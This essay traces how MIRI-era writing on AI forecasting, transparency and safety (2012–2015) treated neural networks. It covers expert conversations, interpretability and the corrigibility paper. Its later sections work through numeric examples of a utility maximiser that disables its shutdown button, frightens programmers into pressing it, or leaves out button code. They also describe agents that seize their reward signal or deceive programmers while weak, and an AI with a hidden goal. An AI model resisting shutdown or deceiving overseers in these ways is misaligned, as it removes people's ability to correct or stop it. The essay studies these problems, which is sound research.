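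AlexNet was evidence on this point. If deep networks had mainly lacked data and computing power, as its makers later argued, then some of the progress that had seemed to require new insight had instead required laborious work on existing methods. One image contest could not show that the same was true of general intelligence, but it should have made the idea more plausible.

Armstrong and Sotala did not discuss neural networks as a method. They classified each forecast by the kind of argument behind it, such as a causal model, an extrapolated trend or a philosophical argument. A forecast of AI from neural networks would therefore be in the same group as a forecast of AI from logic if both extrapolated a trend.

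The 2012 paper contains no case studies, but a sequel does. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five: the proposal for the Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field, Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of early AI, John Searle's Chinese Room argument, Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and Stephen Omohundro's paper on the drives that AIs would have. None is a prediction about connectionism, although the high hopes for backpropagation in the 1980s would have been a natural sixth case. The paper judges that the Dartmouth proposal should have been far more reliable than the predictions of Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, yet the proposal was wildly wrong and Dreyfus was prescient. If the best-qualified people can be that wrong, then AI researchers' low expectations of neural networks in 2010 were also weak evidence against the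 approach.

### Looking for a trend in software

In "When Will AI Be Created?", which MIRI published on 15 May 2013, Muehlhauser accepted the argument that experts' predicted dates for AI are unreliable. He reviewed several surveys, including one whose median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and warned that most of the surveys had questioned people who were already enthusiastic about human-level AI. (Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a broader survey at about this time.) He then considered whether extrapolating trends would give better forecasts.

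Muehlhauser was looking for a measure that improves predictably and on which a particular score would strongly imply AGI. He did not think anyone had found one, but computer chess gave him some hope. At the 1989 computer chess championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human world champion. Of the 43 who answered, only one picked the right year, 1997, and 28 picked a later one. People who simply extrapolated from past progress came very close. Muehlhauser knew of no other software trend that had been as steady over several decades as Moore's law was in hardware.

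ImageNet would not have met Muehlhauser's conditions. In May 2013 it had only three years of results, the last of which was AlexNet's sudden improvement in 2012, and a high score at naming objects in photographs does not imply AGI. He therefore had a reason not to use AlexNet to set a date, but less reason to leave it out of his discussion of how software improves. He wrote there that progress "seems to come in fits and starts", and AlexNet was the best recent example of a sudden advance.

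The version of the essay on MIRI's blog also lists eight events that could speed up or slow down AI, including the end of Moore's law, the exhaustion of easy discoveries, quantum computing and a "Sputnik moment" that sets off a race between governments. The event most closely related to neural networks is a neuroscience breakthrough that would let researchers work out how the brain achieves intelligence and copy it in software. The list does not include a breakthrough in training artificial networks without new understanding of the brain, although one had happened seven months earlier.

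Muehlhauser ended by ruling out only the most confident positions. He thought it unreasonable to be 70% sure that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% sure that it was more than 100 years away. Someone could still have moved from a 65% chance of AI after 2113 to a 65% chance of AI before 2043 because of AlexNet, without breaking either rule. His caution was reasonable, but it made his conclusion compatible with almost any news. After *Superintelligence* came out, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, part of a LessWrong series on Bostrom's book, assigned the essay alongside the first chapter.

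### Returns on better algorithms

Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) is mainly about how much further an AI improves once it can reinvest its intelligence in redesigning itself. When and how such an AI would first be built is not central to the paper. A LessWrong announcement, *New report*, presents the 40,000-word paper as a successor to his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson.

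A small difference in returns can determine whether improvement leads to a modest gain or an explosion. Suppose each improvement makes possible another half its size. The total is then 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2, and the process dies out. If each improvement instead makes possible another of the same size or larger, the total grows without limit.

Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution. Large brains use a lot of energy, so if our ancestors' brains kept growing, extra brain tissue must have become increasingly useful. He thought this was probably because brains had become better wired. If that is right, the value of a bigger brain depends on the algorithm it runs. Researchers were about to test the same idea on artificial neural networks, where better training methods made much larger networks useful.

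MIRI also wanted data on such returns from software, and commissioned a report from Grace, then a visiting researcher. MIRI released the report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, on 2 August 2013, and Grace last revised it that December. Grace (2013) collected records of how fast algorithms had improved. In *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, MIRI listed the six domains as solving logic puzzles known as SAT problems, playing chess and Go, simulating physics, factoring large numbers, solving a type of optimisation problem common in industry, and some forms of machine learning.

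To estimate progress in algorithms, Grace took the total improvement in a field and subtracted the share that came from faster computers. Chess programs, for instance, had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and roughly half of that seemed to come from hardware. Across the fields she studied, better algorithms had contributed between 50% and 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small, steady steps. Such steps are some evidence against a sudden takeoff, since a project can pull far ahead more easily if single insights bring large jumps. She warned, however, that fields with good records may improve fastest.

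In machine learning, Grace charted the accuracy of speech recognition, translation, face recognition and object recognition. Her translation series compares systems from 2008 and 2009, before the deep learning results. For object recognition she plotted scores from PASCAL VOC, an older contest that ended in 2012, but not from ImageNet, the contest in which deep networks rose after AlexNet. Her object recognition charts therefore could not show that rise.

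Her summary reports that gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk steeply over recent decades in various forms of machine learning, but that some vision tasks had "recently seen faster progress". It does not connect this progress with any method, though readers who knew about AlexNet could have guessed at a cause.

Grace pointed out that progress can slow down on one measure while speeding up on another. On ImageNet, the winning error fell by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, 4.7 in 2013 and 5.0 in 2014, so by this measure progress roughly halved after AlexNet. As a share of the previous winner's error, however, the reductions were 36%, 29% and 43%, which makes the 2014 advance the largest.

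AlexNet would also have tested Grace's finding that algorithms improve smoothly. The best ImageNet error had fallen by only 2.4 points in 2011, before dropping 9.4 points a year later. Some of that drop came from the graphics cards that made it practical to train such a large network, so it is unclear how much to credit to algorithms. Researchers at Epoch AI later tried to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms using a hundred vision models. Their paper, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, estimates that better algorithms for ImageNet were worth a doubling of computing power every nine months. AI Impacts now warns that nobody has updated Grace's findings since 2013 and that machine learning, as of 2017, had progressed faster.

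Muehlhauser later explained why he paid little attention to methods. In a study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, he wrote that he mostly wanted to know what machines could do, "not how they do it" (Muehlhauser 2015). He argued that capabilities are easier to predict over the long term, because people have stronger incentives to reach a goal than to reach it in a particular way. This makes sense for forecasting a date, although a method's recent successes can still help to show how close the goal is. It works less well for safety, because if Yudkowsky's 2008 warning about methods nobody understood was right, it matters a great deal which method produces AGI first.

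## The objection that neural networks are opaque

In August 2013, Muehlhauser wrote an essay about how far people could trust AI. It discussed a worry from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter that AGI might come from methods nobody understands. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already returned to this worry in a joint book chapter. All three writers discussed transparency, which is how far a person can inspect a system and understand why it behaves as it does. When a system is opaque, or a "black box", people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between.

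### A loan that nobody can explain

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a bank that uses a machine learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible, because the program is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. Of ten real applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the program accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

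The ten applications show that there is a problem but don't reveal its cause. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that if the program is a complicated neural network or a product of simulated evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it judges people by race. Decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of questions, and Bayesian networks are much easier to inspect. An auditor inspecting one might discover that it was using addresses, and so marking down people who had lived in poor areas.

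Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote the chapter at least nine months before AlexNet's win, when few people outside the field had reason to think that neural networks would soon matter so much. The *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, which contains the chapter, came out in June 2014, according to MIRI's *New chapter in Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). But the draft on Bostrom's website is dated 2011, and a LessWrong post headed *LINK* also gives that year and calls the paper new. When Muehlhauser quoted the passage on neural networks in 2013, it had the same wording as in the draft.

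One reader of the LessWrong post guessed that Yudkowsky had written the part on machine learning. In a conversation that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky confirmed that at least the example was his. Bostrom had asked him for help with the chapter, and Yudkowsky "really reached" for a case because he found the ethics of existing programs neither interesting nor complicated. He was later surprised to learn that something very similar had happened.

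Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought AGI would make inspection both more important and harder. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, since a program whose every move they could foresee would have played no better than they did, but they could be confident that its moves would tend to win. An AGI would act in situations that nobody had foreseen. Its makers could not check its behaviour in all of them, so they would have to verify what it was trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not apply this point to neural networks, but if an auditor cannot find out why a network turned down a mortgage application, an engineer will hardly be able to find out what a much larger one is trying to do.

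### Muehlhauser's argument

In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published on MIRI's blog, Muehlhauser turned the contrast into a general argument. He presented it as "one common view" that he wanted to question.

The argument starts with black-box testing, in which engineers give a program inputs and check the outputs. They can do this with any program, and each success makes them somewhat more confident in it. But they can only try a tiny share of the possible inputs. A picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰.

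Engineers who can also look inside a program have other ways to check it. The most powerful is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification. The proof covers every input, including the rare ones that tests miss. Muehlhauser listed flight control systems, pacemakers and compilers among the software that engineers had fully or partly verified. Chip designers use the method too, especially since an error in one of Intel's processors cost the company $500 million.

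The most useful methods in AI tend to be the hardest to inspect. For this claim, Muehlhauser relied on a 2009 work by Nusser about machine learning in safety-related applications, which put neural networks and support vector machines among the methods that predict well but are hard to interpret. Rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well. Muehlhauser also cited a 2003 graph by Schultz and Cronin that plotted four methods by their transparency and their "robustness", meaning how useful a method is across many kinds of problem. The most robust methods were the least transparent. Muehlhauser conceded that four methods were a tiny sample, but he wrote that the pattern held more broadly.

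For many products, a developer could reasonably give up some transparency for better performance. Muehlhauser finished by arguing that reliability should come before capability in safety-critical systems, and most of all in AGI, because a wrong decision there may do serious and irreversible harm. People who want AI to be safe should therefore invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in tools that make opaque methods easier to inspect.

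Muehlhauser quoted several engineers to show that neural networks are opaque. Kurd explained in 2005 that a network's behaviour is spread across its weights and links, which mean little to an observer. A programmer who inspects a large network sees only millions of numbers. In a logic-based program, by contrast, each statement has an exact meaning, and a reader can check whether one contradicts another. Whitby wrote in 1996 that the safety problems of GOFAI "are as nothing" compared with those of neural networks and evolved programs. Most of these quotations predate 2010, and Muehlhauser mentioned none of the 2012 results.

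Muehlhauser mentioned deep learning only briefly, calling it "another popular machine learning technique", as if it were separate from neural networks, and wrote that it too tends to be opaque. He added that the brain had inspired both, and quoted a textbook on how the visual system seems to detect edges first, then patches, then surfaces and finally objects. The quotation does not explain why deep learning is opaque. If anything, a network that worked in such orderly stages would be easier to understand. In another footnote he reported a way to look for such stages, which Andrew Ng had described in 2011. A researcher searches for the inputs that activate a particular unit most strongly, to get a sense of what the unit has learned to detect.

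### Doubts about the argument

Muehlhauser raised some of the best objections himself. Formal verification is slow and difficult, and it proves only that a program meets its specification. Such a program can still cause harm if its designers did not anticipate a danger.

He also asked what happens to transparency as systems grow. A person can read a logical program with 200 rules more easily than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but this may not hold at 100,000 rules. He noted that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. A whole brain emulation built with the neuroscience of 2013 would also be mostly a black box. These doubts weaken the argument considerably, because an AGI of any design would probably be enormous. It may not help much that small logical programs are easier to read than small neural networks.

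Muehlhauser invited readers to discuss the essay in a LessWrong thread, also called *Transparency in safety-critical systems*. One reader suspected that he was pursuing transparency for its own sake rather than for safety. This reader argued that transparency would not help with a sufficiently complex system, and that it would be better to design systems that are easy to verify. Checking that a list is sorted, for example, is much easier than sorting it. Someone replied that verifying a system part by part already requires access to its parts.

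Another reader thought transparency could do harm, because reviewers who see a program's comments and function names form an idea of what each part does and test it less thoroughly. He preferred to have two teams write the program separately and then test each other's version without seeing the code. The reply gave the example of quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, which needs about 11,000 comparisons for a typical list of 1,000 items but nearly 500,000 for a few unlucky arrangements. A thousand tests on random lists would almost certainly miss these arrangements, while an attacker who read the code could construct one. The reader answered that test cases need not be random. That is true, but a tester who knows which cases to choose usually knows something about how the program works.

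The reader most critical of neural networks defined transparency as the ability to write valid proofs about a system's behavior. By that standard, even the best imaginable training tool would produce a black box. This reader added that if the tool also produced a clear formal model of what the network does, there would be no reason to run the network. That last conclusion is hasty, because a description of the network could be accurate enough to reveal a danger but too incomplete to replace it.

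Someone else asked Muehlhauser how sure he was that a transparent program could be powerful enough to be a Friendly AI. Nobody in the thread replied, although the advice to invest in transparent methods depends on the answer.

### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt in computer science and Dario Amodei in biophysics. All three had doubts about MIRI's strategy. MIRI published a 62-page edited transcript, along with a summary of the disagreements that all five had approved.

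None of the five predicted that AGI would come from hand-written logic. Muehlhauser said the easiest and fastest route was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", with an architecture very different from one people would choose for safety. Steinhardt thought logical approaches were unlikely to reach human level. Amodei did not predict how AGI would arrive, but he supposed that someone, probably Google, might build a system within 10 or 20 years that could see about as well as people do. Yudkowsky expected people and AIs to build AGI together, but he could also imagine a dangerous AI that began as "a big soup of heuristics".

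Even so, Yudkowsky had not kept up with neural networks. He recalled an earlier period when people admired them because nobody understood them, and Steinhardt remarked that neural networks were still around. Yudkowsky replied, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around".

Yudkowsky then brought up deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time, mostly from unlabelled data. He considered them very different from older neural networks because they had a better theoretical basis and researchers could inspect the intermediate units to see what categories were forming. Steinhardt called deep belief networks "new branding of neural networks".

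Yudkowsky knew about deep learning a year after AlexNet, but he seems to have kept the term "neural networks" for the older systems and the attitudes that went with them. Muehlhauser's essay had made a similar distinction. Yudkowsky also thought that the "mystique" of gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights, had faded, though AlexNet had been trained by gradient descent with backpropagation.

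### Opaque eyes and opaque goals

Amodei first asked about perception. He granted that nobody could understand exactly what an image classifier was doing internally, but he doubted that an AI that used one would necessarily be dangerous. It might misperceive things, but a capable AI could learn the limits of its own vision. He asked Yudkowsky at what level of processing designers had to start thinking about a system's overall goals, but did not say whether neural networks as such would have goals.

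Yudkowsky objected to opacity in the parts of a powerful system that decide what it does. He was "basically happy" to attach a learning algorithm to a Friendly AI if programmers understood the algorithm and it learned only facts about the world and made no decisions. He had few worries about the machine learning of 2013 in general, but he would become nervous if an opaque part controlled the AI's thinking or self-modification, or if somebody ran the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon.

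Less than two months later, DeepMind's paper on DQN made that distinction harder to apply. DQN uses one network both to interpret the screen and to estimate how good each move is, so an engineer cannot trust one part to handle perception and inspect only a separate part that selects moves.

Later in the conversation, Amodei asked why Yudkowsky thought that systems "very strongly want to have goals". Yudkowsky said that a sufficiently powerful system considers many paths and picks one that leads to a particular result. He also expected AIs to help design better AIs, and could not see how they would do that without design goals. Amodei suggested that a system might pursue goals in its internal workings while its overall behavior was only to print an answer on a screen. Yudkowsky thought this made no sense. He also thought that a soup of heuristics could later turn itself into an agent with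 something like a fixed goal. Steinhardt and Amodei doubted this.

This disagreement matters because Yudkowsky's case for looking inside a system depends on the system having goals. He accepted that a program that passes 1,000 tests will very probably pass the next one, as long as conditions stay the same. But a superintelligent AI would have options it never had in testing. He imagined an AI that makes people happy in every test, although its real goal, unknown to its programmers, is to make people smile. Once it can produce smiling faces directly, it no longer needs to make anyone happy. The tests would not reveal this danger, but a person who could read the AI's goal would see it in advance.

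Steinhardt and Amodei thought such an AI implausible. Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, so a system that could not cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that this argument applies to beliefs but not to goals. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which it can notice and correct, but an AI with the wrong goal can predict everything correctly and never see evidence that the goal is wrong. His reply is good if an AI keeps its goals separate from its beliefs, as a program with an explicit goal would, but nobody in the conversation established whether a trained network would do so.

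### What they left unsettled

Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this "the linchpin point". Karnofsky divided the issue into two questions, how hard transparency is and how much developers would care about it if nobody pressed them to.

Yudkowsky was pessimistic. He argued that researchers look for a method that works and only afterwards try to understand it. They put in more effort if that proves easy, but give up and use the method anyway if it proves hard. Steinhardt thought that researchers come to understand a method while getting it to work, because they have to debug what they build. He and Amodei expected that examining the internal state of an AI that only answers questions would not be too hard. Yudkowsky imagined asking such an AI for a way to cure malaria.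 The design it produced might contain a second, smaller AI labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator", with an explanation too difficult for anyone to follow.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagreed even about decision trees, one of the transparent methods in the mortgage example. Yudkowsky said that a person can simply read a tree. Steinhardt replied that each test in a tree may be a formula, and that reading it does not help unless somebody can interpret it. For instance, a tree might test whether 0.3 times an applicant's income, minus 0.8 times their debt, plus twice their age, exceeds some number.

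Amodei asked how much more attention to transparency would make a good outcome much more likely, and suggested two, ten or a hundred times as much. Yudkowsky gave no figure, and said that effort alone would not produce a Friendly AI unless the problem of building AI happened to make transparency easy.

Muehlhauser and Steinhardt came closer to a practical answer in a January 2014 conversation, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. Muehlhauser pictured an AI in which a fairly small, formally verified core makes the decisions. The AI could use whatever methods worked for vision and movement outside that core. His model was seL4, a verified operating system kernel that runs alongside unverified software. Steinhardt thought people might reach AGI first by throwing heuristics together, and he favoured better tools for interpreting learned systems. Muehlhauser's plan would let an AI use neural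 networks freely, but only if the decisions stay in the core, so it does not help with a system like DQN, in which the network makes most of the decisions.

### Opacity as a research problem, 2015

By the spring of 2015, Amodei was working on speech recognition with neural networks at the Chinese company Baidu. He and Steinhardt spoke with Karnofsky again, joined by Chris Olah, who had worked on neural networks at Google. The notes, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), attribute few of the general points to a particular speaker. They credit AlexNet's makers with sparking much of the excitement about neural networks and describe DeepMind's Atari results.

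The notes list transparency and fairness among the goals that researchers may have besides accuracy. Their example of fairness is a program that decides on loans without being "implicitly racist". Both goals received fairly little work. According to the notes, part of the difficulty is that researchers can measure accuracy one prediction at a time, while transparency and fairness depend on the whole model or on many predictions together.

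Olah was one of the few people working on the problem. He had drawn networks with so few neurons per layer that a reader could see how each layer transforms the data. At Google he had developed techniques for understanding larger networks and applied them to the company's models, including one for translation.

In 2013 the argument had largely been about whether developers would ever make their systems transparent. In 2015, the three researchers assumed that people would use neural networks, and treated opacity as a neglected problem that a philanthropist might fund work on. They also reported that less research was going on outside supervised learning, which trains systems on labelled examples, as AlexNet was trained. This meant researchers were moving away from the more transparent methods that Muehlhauser had advised investing in.

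### A poor route, or a dangerous one?

The opacity of neural networks is no reason to doubt that they could lead to AGI. Muehlhauser's argument even suggests the opposite, because one step in it is that opaque methods tend to work best. If so, companies that compete on performance will choose them. His "massive kluge" remark two months later shows that he saw this.

Opacity might still have slowed progress on neural networks, because it is hard to improve something that nobody understands. Yudkowsky made a similar point, saying that things are easier to program when you understand them. But according to the 2015 notes, making small changes to a network's architecture was "more of an art than a science", and the field was still advancing quickly. Researchers could try a change, measure the result and keep whatever worked.

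The argument is much better as a warning, though opacity is not dangerous by itself. Steinhardt pointed out that nobody feared Deep Blue even though it was not very transparent. Yudkowsky answered that Deep Blue could reason only about a chessboard and was not powerful enough to go further. An opaque system becomes dangerous when it can do great harm and people have no other good way to find out what it will do. Neural networks did not meet that description in 2013, but Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worried about what would happen if neural networks, or something equally opaque, became far more capable.

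It is less clear what people should have done about the danger. Muehlhauser's advice to favour transparent methods was useful only if one of them could match the capabilities of opaque methods, and he offered no evidence that any would. If none could, following the advice meant not building AGI, or at least waiting until somebody had learned to understand opaque systems. His other suggestion, to develop tools for inspecting opaque systems, did not depend on finding an alternative to neural networks, and it has held up better.

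Olah and Amodei later helped found the AI company Anthropic, where developing such tools, work now known as interpretability research, is a large part of what the company does. In March 2025 its researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced some of the steps a language model takes to reach an answer. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The following month Amodei wrote that the company aimed to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. In 2026 developers still judge their models mainly by testing how they behave, the practice Muehlhauser's argument started from.

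## MIRI's technical papers, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013 Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to AGI was probably a patchwork of machine learning and narrow AI. Meanwhile, MIRI's researchers were writing mathematics about a very different kind of machine, one with exactly specified goals and rules of reasoning. Four papers contain the core of that work. They don't all assume the same kind of agent, and a trained neural network could take the agent's place more easily in some than in others.

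### An agent that acts only on proof

The oldest of the four papers is about AIs that rewrite themselves. A LessWrong post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, announced it in 2013 as an early draft of about 20,000 words for mathematicians. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff did the research and refined it at two MIRI workshops, including the one in November 2012. An agent "tiles" if it approves building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, which in turn approve building others, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

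The agents in this early work are theorem provers, which *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes as logical agents that must prove that their actions achieve some criterion. Suppose such an agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms that an action is safe, and it is considering a smarter successor with the same axioms and rule. Like Deep Blue's programmers, the agent can't predict everything a more capable system will do, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever these axioms prove safe really is safe.

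Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent therefore cannot trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

A trained network could not replace the prover. DQN does not prove theorems, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for it. It also does not approve changes to itself, because the training procedure makes them. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) conceded that the obstacle might look like an artefact of formal logic, but replied that many of the difficulties carry over to early attempts at probabilistic logic. They also suggested that an AI might reserve something like formal proof for its most dangerous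 decisions, such as modifying itself, and reason in other ways otherwise. A network could do much of the thinking in such an AI, as in Muehlhauser's plan for a small verified core.

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he did not show that such agents tile. Twelve years after the original draft, their paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

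### An off switch for a utility maximiser

In a blog post of 18 October 2014, *New paper*, MIRI announced work on a new problem area called corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Among other things, it should let them alter it or turn it off, not deceive them, and repair broken safety measures or at least report them.

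"Corrigibility" (2015) considers an agent that maximises expected utility. Its utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent takes the action whose outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by how likely they are. Under almost any utility function, the agent would achieve less if it were switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. The paper studies this problem in a simple model where the agent takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a final action.

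Soares and colleagues wanted the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, without any incentive to prevent or cause the press. Otherwise it should do its normal task, and any successors it builds should obey the button too. The obvious design uses one utility function that rewards the task when nobody presses the button and another that rewards shutting down when somebody does.

An example with invented numbers shows why this fails. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for completing the task and 2 for being shut down, and the chance of a button press is one half. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 point, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button. If shutdown is worth 20 points instead, the agent expects 15 from leaving the button alone but 20 from frightening the programmers into pressing it. Soares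 and colleagues warned that such an agent might deliberately do harm to get itself shut down.

Setting the value of shutdown to exactly 10 would work here, but not for long. An agent that wins the lottery, for instance, suddenly has more to lose from being switched off. The paper therefore examines a correction that adjusts itself, based on a technique of Armstrong's called utility indifference:

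$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if } o\notin \text{Press}\\[4pt] U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if } o\in \text{Press}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid O\notin \text{Press};\,a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid O\in \text{Press};\,a_1]$$

Here *a*₁ is the first action, *o* is what the agent then observes, and *a*₂ is the final action. *U*ₙ, written with a capital N in the formula, scores the normal task, and *U*ₛ scores shutting down. "Press" is the set of observations from which the agent learns that someone has pressed the button, and 𝔼 means expected value. The term *f* adds the score the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down.

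With the task worth 10 and shutdown worth 2, *f* is 8, so a press is worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as no press. Disabling the button would leave the agent with 9, so it has no reason to do that. If shutdown is worth 20, *f* is −10 and a press is still worth 10. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent's final action can't change *f*, so the agent does best by shutting down properly.

Soares and colleagues then showed where this fails. An agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site might save 0.1 units of effort by leaving out the code that responds to the button. A shutdown would then be disastrous, and *U*ₛ would fall from 2 to −1,000. But *f* would rise to 10.1 + 1,000, which cancels the loss exactly, so the agent expects 10.1 whether or not the button is pressed and leaves the code out. It would do this for any saving, however small, no matter how disastrous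 a shutdown would be.

In the other failure, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching has an expected value of 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. Since the formula values every action by what happens without a press, the agent builds the arm, as though being switched off after tails could prevent tails.

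Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) had introduced the idea with the example of a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI could defeat this safeguard by taking control of the explosives or the person. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version avoids the machinery problem but still makes an agent act on what amount to false beliefs, and so take bad gambles. Soares and colleagues left the shutdown problem open. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress since then on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

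### Where is DQN's utility function?

No part of a DQN agent corresponds neatly to *U*ₙ. The game score is the nearest thing to an explicit goal, but it is a training signal, and the trained network can choose moves without it. The network's output, Q(*s*, *a*), determines its moves, but Q estimates total future score, so it combines what the network has learned about the game with how much each result is worth. To calculate *f*, the agent needs separate estimates of how its task would go if nobody pressed the button and how a shutdown would go if somebody did. DQN gives one number per move, which averages over both cases.

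Programmers could apply the correction during training instead. In the earlier Q-learning example, the target for a move was 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. If an operator stops the game right after the move, no later points follow, so the target drops to 1. A network trained on many such stops would learn to avoid whatever leads to them, even if it had no concept of a button or an operator. The incentive that worried MIRI can therefore arise in a trained network too. The counterpart of *f* would be a bonus of 10.8 at each stop, which restores the target to 11.8.

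This version is much weaker than the original. It depends on the network's estimate of 12, which may be wrong, and it shapes behaviour only through the situations that come up in training. The paper's theorems cover every action available to the agent because the agent maximises *U* by definition, but no definition determines what a trained network will do in situations that did not come up in training.

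Penalties are another natural tool for training a network, but Soares and colleagues rejected them as a solution. They argued that an agent penalized for deception would look for ways to mislead its programmers that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared adding such a penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread. They assumed an agent that searches for gaps in a definition, which DQN does not do, although a far more capable network might.

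The poor fit does not refute "Corrigibility", which notes that making a simple agent shut down is easy and that the problem appears only when an agent can think of disabling the button or manipulating people. DQN could move a paddle but could not think of doing either. The paper also calls it "quite likely" that the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning will look nothing like its own, and suggests that a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation.

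### Agents that learn

MIRI released Soares and Fallenstein's technical research agenda on 23 December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. They divided the work into three challenges: designing agents that reliably pursue their goals, making those agents tolerate human error, and giving them good goals. Four of the six research topics belong to the first challenge. One continues the tiling draft's work on reasoning about smarter successors, and another is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove or disprove.

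Soares and Fallenstein began their discussion of what they called realistic world models with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. At every step, AIXI receives an input and produces an output. It considers every environment a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, discards those its observations contradict, and chooses the outputs with the highest expected reward. No physical computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs.

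Soares and Fallenstein had two main objections to AIXI. AIXI stands outside its environment and exchanges signals with it, whereas a real AI runs on a computer that is part of the world it has to model. AIXI also pursues the reward it observes, so a very capable agent of this type would probably seize control of its reward signal. They thought punishing such an agent for trying would only encourage it to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed.

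DQN takes in frames, produces moves and learns from a reward, as an AIXI-like agent does, and it also does not model itself as part of the world. The complaints about learning from a reward and lacking a self-model would apply to a far more capable successor too.

The agenda's main puzzle about decisions, in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, could also involve a neural network. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and recommends defecting, even though two identical programs with identical inputs, such as two copies of a network with the same weights, must choose alike. But Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general procedure for identifying the best action, and would have found it hard to say what procedure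 a network follows.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015), the last of the four papers, gives a trained network the clearest role. MIRI released it on 29 January 2015 as the final report of six supporting the agenda. It describes a hypothetical system that builds a causal model of the world, predicts the outcomes of its available actions, rates them and takes the action with the best-rated outcome. Labelled examples adjust the ratings. A network could do the rating, much as AlexNet scores photographs.

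Such a network would have to rate outcomes as the system itself represents them, which is difficult because that representation can change. Soares gave the example of an AI meant to make diamond, whose programmers label outcomes by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI then develops a better theory of physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If its classifier can no longer find any carbon atoms, the AI has no reason to prefer one likely outcome to another. A network that reads the internal units of a second network could fail in the same way when further training changes what those units respond to.

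### How close the papers come to deep learning

The corrigibility paper, the agenda and the January 2015 version of the value learning paper never name neural networks or cite work on deep learning, though they come close in several places.

These papers come closest to discussing neural networks in a remark about cats. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that programming a rule to identify cats in images is implausibly hard, but that building a system that learns to identify them is possible. Soares repeated the point a month later for cats in video. Neither paper gives a source, though by then Google's cat detector was over two years old and neural networks had won three ImageNet contests in a row. The cats are an analogy for human values. If people can train a program to recognise a cat without being able to write down what one looks like, perhaps they can also train a program to recognise what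 humans value.

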